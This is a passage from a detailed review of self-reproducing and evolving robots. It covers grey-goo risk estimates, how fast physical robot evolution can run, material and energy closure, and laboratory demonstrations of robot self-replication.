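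His remedy was *relinquishment*, giving up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them. He modeled this on the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons that followed. He admitted that verification would be hard, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate commercial development of the new technologies. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, reports that the essay alerted many watchdog groups to these dangers. One of them, ETC, later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

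The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight. Freitas and Merkle went further and called relinquishment dangerous. They expected a ban to fail, and thought it would mainly slow down responsible groups that might otherwise develop defences. They also pointed out that people have always lived with replicators, such as crops, farm animals and yeast. Engineered bacteria have produced human insulin since 1982. This is a fair reply to the claim that self-replication is uncontrollable in principle, but people's long experience with replicators also includes the resistant bacteria and mosquitoes that Joy cited.

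Joy's argument fits robotics less well than his other two technologies. A bacterium copies itself from common chemicals, but a robot needs motors, batteries and processors, which come from large factories, so knowledge alone is not enough to build one. The step to a robot species has not proved small either, as ARE's years of work on its birth clinic show.

### How fast could replicators consume the living world?

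Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, put numbers on Drexler's scenario. *Ecophagy* means the eating of an ecosystem. He made these assumptions:

- The smallest workable replicator has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10^−18 kg.
- It builds a copy of itself in about 100 seconds.
- All living matter together weighs about 5 × 10^15 kg and is 23% carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of carbon-rich machines.

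The number of doublings from one machine to the maximum is then

log₂ (1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^−18) ≈ 109

At 100 seconds each, 109 doublings take about three hours. Freitas assumed that machines contribute to the work before they are complete, so his formula gives a little over two hours.

The machines would also need time to spread. If they drifted on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would take about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced ones. Machines released by accident from one laboratory would therefore take weeks to spread worldwide even under ideal conditions, though a planned attack could avoid most of that delay by releasing them at many sites.

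Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate that building carbon-rich products releases about 100 megajoules per kilogram, unless the designers make a great effort to save energy. In theory, nearly reversible chemistry could reduce this to 0.1 megajoules, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. He then calculated how long the final doubling must take if the Earth is to stay below a given temperature:

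| Rise in the Earth's average temperature | Final doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92 °C, at which water boils | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas put the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements at about 4 °C of warming. Replicators that stayed below it would need about 20 months to finish consuming the biosphere, and faster ones would produce more heat, so people would notice them sooner. Replicators could avoid thermal detection by working very slowly, but then plants might grow back as fast as the machines consumed them. To outpace this regrowth, they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year.

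The 20-month estimate is probably too long. The figures in the table come from multiplying 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished machine by the entire 5 × 10^15 kg of living matter. The final doubling would add only about 6 × 10^14 kg of machines and release about an eighth as much heat as the table shows. With the same 4 °C limit, that doubling would take a little over two months instead of 19. The heat would still be easy to detect, but there would be much less time to respond. The heat would also appear late. In the 19 °C case, Freitas calculates that heat begins to slow the growth only when the machines weigh about 50 million tonnes. He therefore recommended sampling soil, sea and air directly as well as watching for hot spots by satellite.

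Freitas considered it highly unlikely that such machines would arise purely by accident, because they would be so hard to design. But he took seriously the possibility that they could arise from deliberate experiments with artificial life, perhaps using genetic algorithms, a type of evolutionary algorithm. He called for an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves, with an exemption for simulations. So although he rejected Joy's general remedy, he wanted to stop the kind of experiment that an ecosystem scenario would eventually require.

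### Why the numbers do not fit larger robots

These estimates do not apply directly to robots a metre long. The copying time of 100 seconds depends on microscopic arms that each place about a million molecules per second, while a robot like ARE's takes hours to make. But slower copying offers limited protection, because larger machines need fewer doublings to reach the same total mass. A single 10 kg robot would reach 1.2 × 10^15 kg within 47 doublings, which would take about seven weeks if every robot built one copy a day and never ran short of resources.

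In practice it would run short almost immediately. Freitas's replicators could treat plants and animals as ore because living matter would supply both their carbon and their energy, but metal robots could not. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust but only about 0.1 parts per million of the human body. At that concentration, getting one kilogram of aluminium would take 10,000 tonnes of living matter, compared with about 12 kg of average rock. Freitas concludes that machines made mainly of aluminium, titanium or boron pose less of a direct threat to living things. A robot that mined rock would need equipment for refining the ore and making parts, as well as sunlight or fuel, because rock contains very little usable energy.

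Large robots could still do local damage. They might burn wood for energy or take materials from things people have made. Freitas thought the greatest near-term danger could come from simple replicators living on a single uniform, energy-rich material, and his main examples were tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt roads. The tyre-cutting robots that Eiben, Ellers and colleagues imagined two decades later are uncomfortably similar. But robots of this size are easy to see, and a population that depended on tyres would still need a supply of processors.

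### Does anyone need free-ranging replicators?

Drexler later turned against the "grey goo" scenario he had made famous. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) calls it an "obsolete distraction" and summarises a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix. They argue that a desktop factory with microscopic working parts could make molecular products more simply and efficiently than a swarm of self-copying machines, and would be no more mobile than a printer. Nobody who wanted the products would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. Drexler accepts that such a replicator is physically possible, but he is more worried about what people might deliberately do with powerful technology.

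This argument is convincing for manufacturing on Earth, but much less so against the plans in this dispute. Eiben wants robots to reproduce in places that have no factory, and Ellery wants exponential growth because delivering a complete industry to the Moon would cost too much. Both therefore have an incentive that Phoenix and Drexler's manufacturer lacks. Scientific curiosity is another incentive, and according to Eiben, Ellers and colleagues it drives most of the current research. Still, Phoenix and Drexler's argument is a good reason to ask whether a fixed factory could do the same job as any proposed population of self-reproducing robots.

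Roboticists can also reply that their machines cannot reproduce outside a laboratory, because a birth clinic needs a stock of ready-made parts. If a robot escaped from ARE's laboratory, its battery would soon run flat.

That is a good answer to alarm about present experiments, but not to objections about where the research is heading, because the researchers want to remove this dependence. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues expect that 3D printers will eventually be able to make the missing parts, and Ellery's project has the same aim.

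### Would evolved robots deserve protection?

A different kind of objection is that people might owe something to the robots. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues give two reasons why people might come to see an evolved population as a form of life that deserves moral consideration. The first is that the robots would reproduce, which the researchers consider the crucial biological difference between living and non-living things. The second is that the robots would be products of evolution and not only of human design. People might then feel obligations to them like those they feel towards whales, dogs and cats. They might hesitate to shut down a population, even one that had become dangerous, if doing so seemed more like killing than like switching off a machine.

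These reasons explain why people might feel such obligations better than they justify them. Bacteria and weeds also reproduce and have evolved, but hardly anyone objects to killing them. A common reason for protecting a whale or a dog is that it can suffer, and neither reproduction nor ancestry shows that a robot can. Even if these feelings are mistaken, they could affect how robots evolve, because people grow fond of robots and selection could favour the ones they like. People might give extra energy to a robot with big eyes or appealing sounds, or be unwilling to switch it off. It would then leave more offspring, whether or not it felt anything.

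People also protect species that probably cannot suffer, such as orchids, partly because extinction is permanent. The loss of a robot population need not be, because its operators could store every genotype and learned controller and restart the population later. Closing a birth clinic would also prevent new robots without harming existing ones. Safety and moral consideration would conflict much more for robots that reproduced without a clinic, because stopping them might mean disabling every one.

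If evolved robots could suffer, however, the moral problem would begin long before anyone had to shut them down. Evolution depends on many failures, and EvoSphere's operators would recycle every robot that failed its infancy test. Anyone who thinks such robots could suffer has a reason not to start breeding them.

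## How fast physical robots can evolve

People who hope for self-reproducing robots and people who fear them both assume that physical evolution would be fast enough to matter. Claims about its speed often mix up three rates. *Copies per day* is how many robots a population produces. *Generations per day* is how often offspring replace their parents as breeders. *Adaptation per generation* is how much the population improves with each round of selection. Ellery's replicators, for example, could multiply quickly without adapting at all, because they copy themselves exactly.

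The speed of improvement is the number of generations per day multiplied by the adaptation per generation. Copies per day matter only indirectly, by limiting how many candidates selection can choose from, and the benefit of extra candidates levels off. If the scores of random variants follow a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A thousandfold increase in copies, from 10 to 10,000, therefore multiplies the best variant's average lead over the mean by only two and a half, so exponential growth in numbers does not bring exponential improvement.

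### The mother robot

The best hardware measurements of these rates come from the "mother robot", a Cambridge robot arm that glued cubes into simple crawling machines. *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) reports five experiments with it, each lasting ten generations of ten robots.

A genotype had one to five genes, each describing one building step. The arm turned the half-built robot, picked up either a motorised cube or a smaller wooden one, turned the new cube if necessary, and glued it on top. The gene for a motorised cube also set how far its motor swung and at what point in the cycle, so body and movement could evolve together. The arm then carried the robot to an arena, where a camera measured how far it crawled in four or eight seconds. The fittest genotypes passed unchanged into the next generation,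 and mutation or crossover produced the rest.

The speeds below are averages for the three fastest robots in the first and last generations.

| Surface | What was different about the experiment | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | Each robot had five trials | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 times |
| Carpet | The arm built each design three times | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 times |
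| Carpet | Motor settings stayed fixed, so only bodies evolved | 3.1 | 6.2 | 2.0 times |
| Soft foam | Bodies and motor settings evolved, with one trial each | 2.8 | 6.7 | 2.4 times |
| Soft foam | Evolution started from good earlier designs, with fixed motor settings and some human help | 5.0 | 7.2 | 1.4 times |

Speed roughly doubled on average, but each arrangement had only one run. Some of the gain would have come without inheritance, since the best three of 100 random designs usually beat the best three of ten.

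Doubling over nine rounds of selection is a gain of about 8% per generation. That figure is a poor basis for extrapolation because in the first four experiments one type of body took over the population and improvement slowed. Brodbeck and colleagues attribute this mainly to the construction process, in which a robot had to stay upright after every step. In the fifth experiment, a person steadied robots that would have toppled, and new successful bodies were still appearing in the last generation. That experiment also had better starting designs and more frequent changes to the body, so it does not isolate the effect of steadying the robots.

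The University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species* reports that designing, building and testing each robot took about ten minutes. Running without a break, the mother robot could make 144 robots a day, or about 14 generations of ten. It was limited more by how few robots it could make than by how many generations it could run. The bacteria in Richard Lenski's long-running evolution experiment go through only six or seven generations a day, but each flask ends the day with hundreds of millions of them.

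It also could not make more mothers. In the World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?*, Fumiya Iida, who led the project, explains that the offspring were too simple to become mothers themselves. The rate therefore could not exceed 144 a day, however well the offspring performed.

### A million minutes

Ten generations is very few for an evolutionary algorithm. Jakobi's maze controllers needed about 1,000, with a fixed body. Suppose engineers wanted 1,000 generations of 100 robots at the mother robot's pace:

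100 robots × 1,000 generations × 10 minutes = 1,000,000 minutes

That is 694 days, or nearly two years on one machine. More machines shorten it, up to a point:

| Machines | Most robots per day | Time per generation of 100 | Time for 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 694 days |
| 10 | 1,440 | 100 minutes | 69 days |
| 100 | 14,400 | 10 minutes | 7 days |
| 1,000 | 144,000 | 10 minutes | 7 days |

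With 1,000 machines, 900 would stand idle unless the population grew. Each robot must be built and tested before it can be selected as a parent for its performance, so adding machines cannot shorten a generation to less than ten minutes. Longer tests raise this minimum. If each robot spent an hour learning to use its body, 1,000 generations would take 49 days even with 100 machines and 100 practice areas. If each robot were tested on whether it could survive for a month in a rainforest, 1,000 generations would take more than 80 years.

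Using 100 machines would not reduce the total of 100,000 robots. In Cambridge, people took each robot apart by hand and cleaned off the glue. If that takes five minutes per robot, keeping up with 100 machines would require 50 people working round the clock. Adaptation per generation would also stay the same, because each generation would still contain 100 candidates.

Robots with onboard sensors and computers take much longer to make than glued cubes. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben assumes 12 hours to manufacture a body, 10 seconds to install a new controller and one minute for a trial. Building a thousand new bodies and testing each once would then take a single birth clinic about 501 days, whereas installing and testing a thousand new controllers in one existing body would take 19 hours. Parallel clinics could build a whole generation at once, but 1,000 generations would still take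 at least 500 days.

Eiben considers this a serious reason why real-world evolution might not work. He suggests three ways to get more from each robot built. The first is to let the robot learn by testing many controllers on the same body. By his figures, 100 trials would add less than two hours to the 12 hours of building. The second is to have a program reject some genotypes before anyone builds them, for example because the robot would have no motor, although ARE found that discarding unbuildable designs eliminated whole lineages. The third is to estimate some scores from earlier trials instead of measuring every one.

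### Spending the time well

*Out of Time* (2022) tested how much the order of work matters when the clock, and not the number of generations, ends the experiment. The robots were simulated versions of magnetic modules that a person can snap together in about 20 seconds each. Every run had 48 hours on a simulated clock, which counted assembly and disassembly as well as trials of about 38 seconds. The comparison covered three methods, with 40 runs each:

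- An ordinary genetic algorithm built each robot, tested it once and took it apart.
- A modified version tested five extra controllers before taking the robot apart.
- An algorithm called Edhmor kept a robot largely assembled through several rounds of small changes, such as moving one module, and tested each variant.

For a typical robot of ten modules, the time budget works out roughly as follows:

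| Method | Assembly time per module | Time per body | Bodies in 48 hours | Trials in 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 seconds | 438 seconds | 395 | 395 |
| Five extra controllers | 20 seconds | 628 seconds | 275 | 1,650 |
| Ordinary | 40 seconds | 838 seconds | 206 | 206 |
| Five extra controllers | 40 seconds | 1,028 seconds | 168 | 1,010 |

The ordinary algorithm spends over 90% of its time assembling and disassembling robots, and it produced the worst ones. The version with extra controllers did better despite completing fewer generations, and Edhmor did best. The gaps widened when assembly was slower. Generations per day can therefore be a misleading target, since a method with fewer generations may adapt more in the same time.

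These savings depend on parts that are easy to take apart, unlike a printed plastic skeleton such as ARE's. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, avoided rebuilding by using a four-legged robot with legs of adjustable length. Switching to a new body took only as long as adjusting the legs, but every body had four legs.

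Even methods that are efficient in simulation are slow in hardware. In the inheritance experiments by de Bruin and colleagues, each robot had only 30 learning trials, but one run still used 500 generations of 20 new bodies. Building those 10,000 bodies at 12 hours each would take one clinic almost 14 years.

### Why more mutation does not help for long

Raising the mutation rate to make up for slow generations fails beyond a certain point. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out why in 1971 while studying self-copying molecules, and his reasoning applies to any copied genotype.

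Let L be the number of entries in the genotype and u the chance that copying changes any one of them. Let σ be the number of offspring that the best genotype leaves for every one that its rivals leave. A copy contains no errors with probability (1 − u)^L, so the best genotype can hold its place in the population only if

σ × (1 − u)^L > 1, or approximately u < (ln σ) / L

This limit is the *error threshold*. Above it, mutation spoils copies of the best genotype faster than selection multiplies them, so the population loses that genotype even though it leaves the most offspring. In the table, each genotype has 100 entries, and the best one leaves twice as many offspring as the others. The last column gives the chance that an offspring gains one particular improvement and no other change.

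| Mutation rate per entry | Copies without errors | σ × (1 − u)^L | Chance of one clean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.81 | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 1.21 | 0.30% |
| 0.7% | 50% | 0.99 | 0.35% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.73 | 0.37% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.01 | 0.03% |

The threshold lies just below 0.7%. A program can safely exceed it by storing the best genotype and copying it without mutation, as the mother robot's program did with its fittest designs. But storage does not improve the values in the last column, which peak at a mutation rate of 1/L, or one change per genotype on average. At a rate of 5%, an improvement nearly always comes with several other changes that may cancel it out.

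The model is simplified in that it treats every other change as harmful. Many mutations make no difference, so real populations can often tolerate higher mutation rates. The main result for robots is that the threshold falls as the genotype grows, to about 0.07% with 1,000 entries, so more complicated robots need more accurate copying. This limit would apply in full to robots that reproduced on their own, with no central store of good genotypes.

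When the mother robot's program mutated valid genotypes with one gene, about 19% of the results were unbuildable or otherwise invalid, compared with 55% for genotypes with three genes. The program caught these failures before the arm picked up a cube, so they wasted only computing time, but a bad mutant that passed the checks still took ten minutes.

### Evolving in the simulator and building the winners

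All these delays come from building every candidate, including the failures. Evolving robots in simulation and building only the winners, as the GOLEM project did, is hard to beat for speed.

In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues used a laptop simulator that tested ten designs in under 30 seconds, including the time to work out how to improve each one. That is at least 1,200 designs an hour, compared with six for the mother robot. The rate can be far higher when only the controller changes. In 2014, the search that mapped gaits for the damaged six-legged robot averaged about 119,000 trials an hour on a single computer.

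Graphics processors have since made it possible to search very large numbers of robot bodies. Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, simulated 10,000 soft robots at once on four processors. Over 1,000 generations, they explored about 10 million bodies and gave each one 35 rounds of controller training, for a total of about 350 million simulated trials. Even if the run took a year, it averaged about 40,000 trials an hour. The mother robot would need 190 years to build and test 10 million robots once each.

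Strgar and colleagues then built one of the designs, and it moved as it had in simulation. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and they had first filtered the designs for ease of manufacture. The laboratory could not make most of the designs the search explored. The simulated robots could have hundreds of independently powered springs, whereas the physical one had four.

A later system, which ran entirely in simulation, also avoids training a separate controller for each body. Strgar and Kriegman (2025), in *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, trained one neural network on more than 10 million random bodies. They used it to score 8,192 new designs per generation, with a mutation rate of one change per genotype, the optimum in the simple model above. The search quickly found good bodies, but the population converged on near-copies of designs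 the network already controlled well. Retraining the network briefly in every generation kept the designs varied and improved their performance.

A simulated trial is less informative than a real one wherever the simulator is wrong, but simulation allows so many more trials that even an inaccurate simulator is useful for discarding poor designs. Brodbeck and colleagues suggest using simulation to choose which robots the arm should build. If a simulator screened 1,000 genotypes in an hour and passed on the best ten, a generation would take 160 minutes instead of 100, and selection would have 100 times as many candidates. For environments that engineers can describe reasonably well, there is little reason to build the designs the simulator rejects. Fully physical evolution makes sense mainly where nobody can write a useful simulator, and tests in those environments are also likely to take longest.

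### Design by gradient

Some design methods are also faster than evolution in simulation. Matthews and colleagues designed a walking robot without using a population or mutation. Their simulator is *differentiable*, meaning it can calculate how a slight change in any part of the body would alter the robot's speed.

The robot began as a soft rectangle, 20 by 14 cm, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle placed at random. The program simulated the robot, then worked backwards through the simulation to find which way to move or resize each hole and which way to move each muscle, adjusting 320 numbers in all. Measuring the effect of each number by trial and error would take at least 320 extra simulations, but the backward calculation finds all the effects at once. The program changed all the numbers together and repeated the process. After nine revisions, the robot, which had barely moved at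 first, covered half its own length per second.

From 100 random starting points, the average final speed was 0.45 body lengths per second. The average fell to 0.31 when the program could change only the holes, and to 0.08 when it could change only the muscles. Ten random designs produced almost no movement, and an evolutionary algorithm limited to ten trials could do no better, because it would use them all on its initial population. The bodies consistently developed legs, although the starting shape had nothing resembling them.

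Matthews and colleagues cast one robot in silicone and drove it with compressed air. It travelled significantly further than an unoptimised robot, but the test surface was dusted with cornstarch to match the simulator's friction, and rails kept the robot straight. Building the robot took longer than the seconds needed to design it, because making the moulds and joining the two halves required manual work.

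The method needs changes that can be made gradually, such as widening a hole, which rules out adding or removing whole parts such as batteries. Matthews and colleagues accept that their approach may not extend to metal parts and rotary motors. The method can also stop at a design that no small change would improve, even when a very different design would be better. Strgar and colleagues therefore used gradients to train controllers and evolution to add and remove parts of the body.

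### Designs from language models

Proposing better candidates can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) describes systems in which a language model generates new bodies inside an evolutionary loop, and later tests show which ones are good. In *RoboMoRe* (2025), the model also wrote the reward used to train the controller, because a reward that suits one body may limit another's performance.

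Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Becomes Memory*, measured the benefit on seven tasks for simulated soft robots. In each generation, GPT-5.5 proposed 15 bodies and random mutation produced 10 more. After each round of tests, the model updated a written list of design rules, such as supporting a column of muscle with a rigid frame. On average, the system reached the final score of an ordinary genetic algorithm 1.66 times faster. The benefit varied widely by task, with final scores 28% higher for carrying an object but nearly identical for walking on flat ground. The averages come from only three runs.

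If that speed-up carried over to hardware, Eiben's 501 days would become about 300. The error-threshold argument assumes that mutations are random, so informed proposals weaken it too. A model that lengthens a leg and strengthens its joint in the same step can change several entries at once without the losses that random changes usually cause.

*LACE-CRAFT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of candidates further. Its language models analyse recordings of the current best robot, propose changes to its body and reward, criticise each other's proposals and combine them. New robots inherit the best robot's controller. The system tested 30 new pairs of body and reward per task. On five simulated tasks, it scored 6% to 92% higher than an earlier language-model method that tested the same number of pairs, though it also used some extra training on existing robots. The changes could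 not add or remove joints, which makes it much easier to inherit a controller but rules out additions such as a fifth leg. Wen and colleagues also built a prototype that walked indoors.

Thirty bodies at 12 hours each would occupy a birth clinic for only 15 days, so methods for speeding up simulation could also make physical testing practical. *Co-Design Gym* (2026) argues that prototyping is now affordable enough to do this kind of design outside the simulator, while Song and colleagues call the cost of fabrication prohibitive. Both can be right, since a laboratory may have the money for 30 prototypes but not for 10,000.

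Slow manufacturing is therefore only partial reassurance for anyone worried about runaway evolution. The time it takes to build and test each generation would limit robots that evolved entirely by themselves, but not a population that received its genotypes from a computer. Under ARE's plan to link physical and simulated populations, for example, each robot that leaves the birth clinic could be hundreds of simulated generations ahead of the one before.

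## Whether robots can build robots without human supplies

A computer can generate genotypes far faster than a birth clinic can use them, but the clinic also needs motors, batteries and chips, which the computer cannot supply. Whether a robot population could grow without human suppliers therefore depends on its closure, the share of its own needs that it can meet.

### Four kinds of closure

A system can have a high degree of one kind of closure and none of another. *Parts closure* is the share of its components that a system makes itself, including the screws. *Materials closure* is the share of the metals, plastics and chemicals for those parts that it extracts and refines. *Energy closure* covers the power for building the copies and running them afterwards. A system has *information closure* if it holds every design and program that copying requires and makes every decision itself, so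 that nobody has to load software into the offspring or steer the parent.

Taylor and Dorin call a machine completely self-reproducing only if it also collects and processes its raw materials. Assembling a copy from supplied parts is much easier. They also suggest that a group of different machines could meet this standard collectively if between them they built a copy of every machine in the group. For example, a digger, a smelter and an assembler might together reproduce all three machines, even if none could copy itself alone.

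The ARE project found that a 3D printer can make a robot's frame but not good motors or electronics. A motor combines magnets, a steel core, bearings and fine insulated wire. A robot that moves about freely usually needs a battery as well, and each battery cell contains several purified chemicals in thin layers, sealed against moisture. Chips are the hardest to make, because manufacturers must etch millions or billions of features into extremely pure silicon, in plants that can cost billions of dollars and are far more complicated than any robot. A population that made its own chips would also have to copy the chip plant, the tools in it and the machines that made those tools.

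Ellery's lunar replicator would use vacuum tubes instead of chips, but it would still need scarce materials. In Ellery and Eiben's scheme, tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium come from asteroid metal at particular places on the Moon. The machines need these elements to make tool steel, vacuum-tube cathodes and ferrite magnets for motors. Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon and would arrive from Earth as salt, which is needed in the planned chemistry for another type of magnet, clear glass and silicone plastics. Ellery and Eiben would deliberately use both dependencies to restrain replication. They also warn that central supply points would become traffic bottlenecks as the number of machines grew.

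### How imports limit growth

Suppose each new robot needs 4 kg of parts that the population cannot make, and 400 kg of these parts arrive every day. In the long run,

copies per day ≤ 400 kg ÷ 4 kg = 100

however many robots are available to do the building. The table starts with one robot and assumes that every robot builds one copy a day when it has the parts. Unused parts go into a store.

| Day | Robots with unlimited parts | Robots with 400 kg of imports a day |
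|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 9 | 512 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,001 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,001 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 3,001 |

The limit makes no difference for the first nine days, because the early deliveries exceed what the few robots can use. On the tenth day the store runs out, and the population then grows by 100 a day. By day 30, about 2,900 of the 3,000 robots have nothing to build with. A short demonstration could therefore show exponential growth even in a system that depends entirely on deliveries.

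If a 40 kg robot needs 4 kg of imported parts, its closure is 90% by weight, and a fixed supply of 400 kg of imports a day is enough for 100 robots a day. Raising closure to 99% would allow 1,000 a day, but growth would still be linear. The last 1% is also likely to be the most difficult, since it would include the chips. But chips are light, so linear growth could still be fast. If each robot needed only 10 grams of imports, the same 400 kg would be enough for 40,000 robots a day, or nearly 15 million a year.

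Wear further limits the size of the population. If robots last 1,000 days and nobody reuses their imported parts, a population that builds 100 a day levels off at 100,000, because by then 100 wear out every day. But if the robots did profitable work and their owners spent the proceeds on more parts, deliveries could grow exponentially for as long as the suppliers kept up. The growth would then depend on human industry as much as on the robots.

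An import limit restricts the size of a robot population but does not stop it from evolving. A population that builds 100 varied robots a day and loses 100 can evolve indefinitely. Selection could also favor designs that cope better with the shortage. One that needed 2 kg of imports instead of 4, or that took parts from other robots, might leave more offspring. Low closure therefore protects much better against the risk of multiplication than against the risk of maladaptation.

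### Copies that formed without steering

In 2005, a robot made of identical cubes copied itself in Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University. Lipson, who had earlier co-created the GOLEM robots, reported the work with Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams in *Self-reproducing machines* (2005). According to the university's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), only two physical devices had replicated before. One assembled Lego parts as it moved along tracks, and the other was a set of wooden tiles that tumbled into a new arrangement when someone shoved them.

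Each Cornell cube was about 10 cm across, with electromagnets on its faces. It was split in two along a diagonal, and its halves could swivel against each other, so a stack of cubes could bend like an arm. A stack of four copied itself as follows:

1. It bent over and set its top cube on the table.
2. It bent to one side, picked up a new cube from a feeding station and placed it on the first.
3. It repeated this with further cubes. Because a stack cannot reach over another of the same height, the unfinished copy helped by moving itself.

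The copying took two and a half minutes. According to Assembly Magazine, a microcontroller in each cube ran a schedule of movements governed by time and contact. Zykov and colleagues report that they intervened only to refill the two feeding stations. The published sequence shows one copy being made.

The robot assembled its copy by itself but made none of the parts. Each cube came with its motor, magnets and computer, and the table supplied the power. If every copy could have started building immediately, ten doublings would have taken 25 minutes and used 4,092 new cubes. Lipson told Live Science that making robots with more cubes posed practical difficulties.

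People had also loaded the replication program into every new cube beforehand, so the Cornell robot did not need to copy it, whereas von Neumann's machine copies its tape into its offspring. A change to one robot's program would not have passed to the cubes it added. Despite the paper's title, this was self-replication without the heritable variation that evolution needs.

Lipson did not claim that the cubes were self-sufficient. He and the mathematician Bryant Adams had argued that replication is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings. Rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and hardly at all in deep space. This is fair, since no organism makes its own energy or elements. But the laboratory supplied the robot with finished cubes, each a quarter of a robot, which are much closer to the final product than the grass a forest supplies to a rabbit. Weiss reported in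 *Science News* that Lipson's ideal was a machine that would build others from materials on hand.

The next demonstration used living material: *xenobots*, small clumps of cells taken from frog embryos. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, put 12 of them into a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. Each xenobot was a ball of about 3,000 cells that swam by beating tiny hairs on its surface. As the balls swam at random, they pushed loose cells into piles. The cells in a pile stuck together, and a pile of at least 50 could develop into another swimming ball within five days. No new balls formed in dishes without xenobots, so the swimming was necessary.

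People supplied everything else. For each round, they moved the offspring to a new dish with fresh loose cells. The xenobots produced one generation of offspring in four of five trials and two in the fifth. The offspring became smaller each time, until they were too small to swim. The announcement *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* (Brown, 2021) describes xenobots building copies "again and again", but it also quotes Sam Kriegman, who later led the metamachine group, as saying it is very hard to keep the system reproducing.

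An evolutionary algorithm then searched in simulation for a parent shape that would keep the process going longer. It found a C shape, whose opening gathers loose cells. Douglas Blackiston, a biologist on the team, built such parents by hand, and in three trials they led to up to four generations. But their offspring were ordinary balls. The C shape was not heritable, so its advantage could not accumulate over generations.

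Each loose cell contained a complete frog genome and its own store of energy, so it was a far more sophisticated supply than a Cornell cube. The process stops if people withhold the cells. Kriegman and colleagues also used a simulation to estimate whether xenobots could do useful work at an exponential rate. The simulated xenobots switched on lights by bumping into loose wires and closing electrical circuits. The program kept replacing the loose cells and divided the offspring between two new dishes each round. Even with these supplies, the number of lit lights grew only with the square of time.

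### Copies that a person steered

Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, next built robots that grow by absorbing parts. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) set two rules for the process. The robots may get physical help only from other robots made of the same components, and people may provide only energy and, as material, robots or robot parts. The component in their experiments is a bar with its own motors and batteries and a magnetic connector at each end. It is 28 cm long and can extend to 43 cm.

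Six loose bars joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star. These merged into a flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded against an obstacle into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a downward slope. In another experiment, a robot dropped a bar that represented one with a flat battery and replaced it with another bar it found.

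A person at a keyboard controlled the bars in every physical experiment. Folding the tetrahedron was so difficult that the team spent 37 attempts adjusting the course while the operator learned the controls. The first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. To find out whether the shapes could form by chance, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each with random motor commands. The flat shape appeared in 44% of them and the tetrahedron in none. They argue that the bars could still "grow" without guidance, since the operator had shown that the step is possible. That is true in principle, but no successes in 2,000 runs suggests a chance below about 0.15% per run, and it could be far lower.

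One experiment came closer to reproduction. A tetrahedron with a walking stick climbed onto a raised platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a triangle and a star by the corner where they met. The free ends of the star connected to the triangle, completing a second tetrahedron. The experimenters tried various arrangements over 61 trials, and the final arrangement produced three tetrahedra in ten attempts. Each new robot had one fewer bar than its helper, and the experimenters did not test whether it could help build another.

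The materials for each bar cost more than $200. Taking bars from other robots saves that expense but does not increase the population, because a robot that absorbs another leaves one robot fewer. Such recycling can sustain a population and reduce its imports, but growth still requires new bars. Lipson's argument is mostly about upkeep. In Columbia Engineering's *Robot Metabolism*, he says that robots must learn to take care of themselves because people cannot be relied on to maintain all the robots that society will depend on. A stock of spare modules might be enough for that, even if the robots made none of their own parts.

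In October 2026 the group reported actual copying in *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each module has two triangular segments with motorised joints between them and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a "trilobite" and five make a "seal". The parent seal went to five loose modules in turn, and each one attached magnetically. The five new modules folded into a second seal while still connected to the first, and the two then pulled apart. The parent kept all its original modules, unlike the Cornell stack, which had given its top cube to its copy. The trilobite copied itself in the same way from three loose modules.

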